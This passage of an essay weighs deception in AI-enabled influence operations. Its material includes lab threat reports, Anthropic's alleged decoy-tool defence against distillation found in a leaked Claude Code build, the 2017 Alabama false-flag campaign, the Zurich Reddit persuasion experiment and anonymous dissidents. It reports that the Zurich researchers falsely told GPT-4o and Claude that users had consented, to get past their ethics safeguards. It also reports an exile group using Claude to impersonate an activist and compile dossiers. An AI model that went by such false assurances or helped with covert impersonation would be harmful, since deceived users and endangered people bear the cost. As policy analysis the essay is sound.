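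OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. This is a good reason for a company not to run its own foreign policy, but a weaker reason for it to help with a deception. A company that refuses to help leaves the decision with the government, just as a printer who refuses to print forged leaflets does not stop the government from printing them.

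However, a government may act against a lab that refuses to support some uses of its models. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reports that the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that this ruling still stood. The dispute did not concern influence operations, but a lab that refused to support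 one would have to consider that the government might respond in the same way.

### Supplier and investigator

The labs also investigate misuse of their own products, and their threat reports provide much of the evidence on AI influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations with no exception for democracies, and its definition would have covered the Pentagon's accounts that posed as Filipinos.

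The labs do publicly identify operations run from democracies. In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta exposed Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Stoic's fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and praised Israel's military to audiences in the United States, Canada and Israel. In June 2025 OpenAI linked comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. to a marketing company in the Philippines.

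Anthropic published nine influence cases in September 2026. One involved the French advertising agency, and another involved a Kenyan operator who ordered tweets in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous praise for a cabinet minister. Anthropic tied a third case, with about 300 fake influencer accounts, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner. It did not attribute any of the nine to the United States or another Western government.

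The absence of American operations from these reports is weak evidence that there are none, because outsiders cannot tell which of several explanations is right. Western governments may not run such operations with these tools, or may use other suppliers. The labs may not look very hard at their own government customers, or may find something and say nothing. They may also be unable to see what those customers do, and OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings. Meta, Facebook's parent company, showed in 2022 that a firm can do better, when it linked covert accounts it had removed to people associated with the US military.

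The labs have commercial interests in some of what they investigate. One of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI called the wider debate legitimate, but it needs data centres. Readers may suspect it of using a minor foreign campaign to discredit local opponents. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* presented a threat report and examples from the company's national security staff in the same newsletter.

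The best answer is to publish evidence that others can check. Anthropic releases the domains and account names it finds. It began its investigation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had independently identified the people involved. A lab could also publish how many waivers of its rules on deception it has granted each year, and to what kinds of customers, without naming any operation.

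### Decoys against copying

AI labs also have attackers. Distillation means training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, which is normal when the developer owns both models or has permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of covertly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone.

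Anthropic accidentally revealed one possible countermeasure on 30 March 2026, when it published a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a file that let anyone read the source code. Fortune (2026) covered the leak, and in *Inside Claude Code* a company spokesperson blames human error. The developer alex000kim (2026) found a feature in the code that sends a request for Anthropic's servers to add definitions of fake tools to the model's instructions. Anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would then teach that model to use tools that do not exist. The security firm Trend Micro described the same feature. The code proves that Anthropic built the feature, but not that the company ever switched it on, and Anthropic's September account of its defences does not mention decoys.

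This may be an acceptable way to deceive an attacker, since the copiers act first, using false identities and stolen payment cards. But Fabre would not let a state deceive people merely for economic advantage, and protecting a product looks close to that. Anthropic argues that copying also creates a security risk, because copied models lose the safeguards that stop people from using them to make weapons or break into computers. Just Security accepts that the American government has its own security interest in stopping the copying, but notes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much the copiers gain.

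The decoys would also reach people who have copied nothing. According to alex000kim's reading of the code, the feature applies to sessions in Anthropic's own command-line program, so ordinary customers would receive them too. Most would never notice, though a programmer inspecting the logs might be confused. Anthropic also says that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. Decoys meant for Moonshot could therefore reach its unsuspecting customers.

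A better version would send decoys only to accounts that Anthropic's detection software had already flagged. Anthropic would also announce that it uses decoys, so that they deter copiers as well as mislead them.

The same leak revealed an "undercover mode", which strips internal names and signs of Claude Code from work that Anthropic's staff contribute to public software projects. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that this may let the company test unannounced models discreetly. Leaving out a label is milder than inventing a person, and a real employee submits the work. But a volunteer who wants to know whether AI wrote a contribution has some reason to feel misled.

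### Copying Russian tactics in Alabama

American political operatives tested the case for civil society deception in 2017. That December Doug Jones, a Democrat, beat the Republican Roy Moore in a special election for a Senate seat in Alabama by about 22,000 votes. A year later The New York Times revealed that a group of Democratic-aligned technology experts had secretly imitated Russian tactics during the campaign. They posed on Facebook as conservative Alabamians, tried to divide Republicans and promoted a write-in candidate who might take votes from Moore. In an internal report, the group also boasted of a "false flag" operation to suggest that Russian bots were supporting Moore on Twitter.

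One participant was Jonathon Morgan, co-author of *The ISIS Twitter Census* and head of New Knowledge, a company that tracked disinformation. He told the Times that the project was a small experiment to understand the tactics, not an attempt to change the result, and that the bot scheme was unfamiliar to him. The money came from a group funded by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

The project cost about $100,000 in a race that cost $51 million, so it probably made little difference, although according to one internal document it moved enough votes to elect Jones. The aftermath was more damaging. Facebook suspended Morgan's account and several others. Hoffman apologised and said he had not known what his money was paying for. Jones, whom the project was meant to help, called for a federal investigation.

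The story broke two days after the Senate Intelligence Committee had published New Knowledge's research on Russian trolls. Anyone who wanted to dismiss that research could now point out that the company's chief executive had been caught imitating Russian interference. Fortunately, on the same day as New Knowledge's research, the committee had published a second study, by Oxford researchers and Graphika, which reached broadly similar conclusions, so a true account of the interference did not depend on New Knowledge alone.

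To put off moderate Republicans, a second group of activists had set up a fake movement of Baptists who supported Moore and wanted to ban alcohol. Matt Osborne, who worked on it, argued that Democrats who refused such methods were fighting with one hand tied behind their backs. Yayboke and others make the same argument for governments, but it is weaker here. Osborne held no public office and had no duty to protect Alabama, and the people he deceived were voters choosing their own senator. Moore's opponents could also make an honest case against him, because several women had publicly accused him of pursuing or abusing them when they were teenagers.

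### An experiment on people who had not agreed

The University of Zurich researchers who put AI personas on Reddit had a better motive, which was to learn how persuasive AI is in a real setting before malicious actors did. From November 2024 they posted on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members that forbids undisclosed AI comments. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posts.

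The researchers told the moderators that they had broken the forum's rule because the subject was so important to society. In April 2024, an ethics committee at the university had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The moderators complained that the researchers had later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

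The researchers also deceived the AI models, falsely claiming in the prompts that the Reddit users had given informed consent, so there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. They used GPT-4o and Claude, among other models, and the experiment would clearly break OpenAI's and Anthropic's current rules, since neither company makes a general exception for research. Google does allow scientific exceptions, but a reviewer would have to decide whether they cover an AI posing as a trauma counsellor.

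The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter ethical review. Abandoning publication removed most of the scientific benefit that was supposed to justify the deception.

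An alternative that deceived nobody already existed. OpenAI had taken posts from the same forum, asked its models to write replies in a closed test and paid people to judge how persuasive the replies were, though that method provides less evidence about how real users behave.

### Hiding a name and borrowing one

After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, the government arrested more than 2,000 people, including journalists. In August, a group of Venezuelan news outlets and Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, began broadcasting news through two AI-generated presenters called El Pana and La Chama, roughly "the buddy" and "the girl". In their first broadcast, the presenters told viewers that they were not real, but that journalists had gathered and checked the news. Carlos Eduardo Huertas, the director of Connectas, said the aim was to protect colleagues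 from persecution.

The broadcasts hid almost nothing except which reporters had worked on each story. Viewers knew that the faces were artificial and which organisations were responsible for the broadcasts. They could not judge an individual reporter's record, but they could still judge the outlets. Disclosing the method did not weaken it, because there was no real presenter for the police to arrest.

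An Iranian exile group used similar technology very differently. Anthropic linked the operation that cloned an activist's account to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement, and its political wing. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style. As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI. The group also made artificial presenters who looked like average Iranians and hid that they were artificial. It compiled files on people inside Iran, some including arrest histories, that would put those people in great danger if the authorities obtained them.

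Both groups oppose repressive governments, but that opposition alone cannot justify the Iranian operation. The Venezuelans hid their names from the police, while the exiles hid their identities from the people they wanted to persuade and put those people at risk without asking them.

The same difference separates an anonymous dissident from a foreign persona. In 2011 readers around the world followed *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, a blog supposedly written by Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American lesbian. When a post announced that armed men had seized her, supporters campaigned for her release. The author was Tom MacMaster, an American man studying in Edinburgh. Gay Syrians said he had put them in greater danger and made their own accounts harder to believe. A woman who really was in Amina's position could have used the same invented name without wronging anyone, because readers believed the blog based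 on where its author was and what she had lived through.

That suggests that a false detail is fairly harmless if it hides a speaker from people who would hurt her, but becomes impersonation when it gives readers an unearned reason to believe her. A woman in Tabriz who says she lives in Shiraz may be protecting herself. If she then describes a massacre in Shiraz as an eyewitness, she is deceiving her readers about whether she saw it. A dissident who runs 50 accounts also goes beyond hiding, because she misleads people about how many others agree with her.

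Some cases are still hard to judge. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman, handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", though she had acted almost alone. The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with her, calling anonymity a shield against the tyranny of the majority. Her signature misleadingly suggested a group, but a few leaflets in one town could not make a minority view look like the majority's, as a thousand AI accounts might.

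The labs' rules do not yet handle this distinction well. Anthropic forbids customers from unmasking pseudonymous people to harm them, which would protect the woman in Tabriz. But read literally, its ban on personas that mislead people about a message's origin could stop her from using Claude to maintain a pen name or disguise her writing style. Anthropic could add an exception for individuals who hide their identity for safety and claim no experience, expertise or following that they lack. The exception would not cover a foreign ministry that invents a fact-checker in Bangui, because the ministry would be falsely claiming all three.
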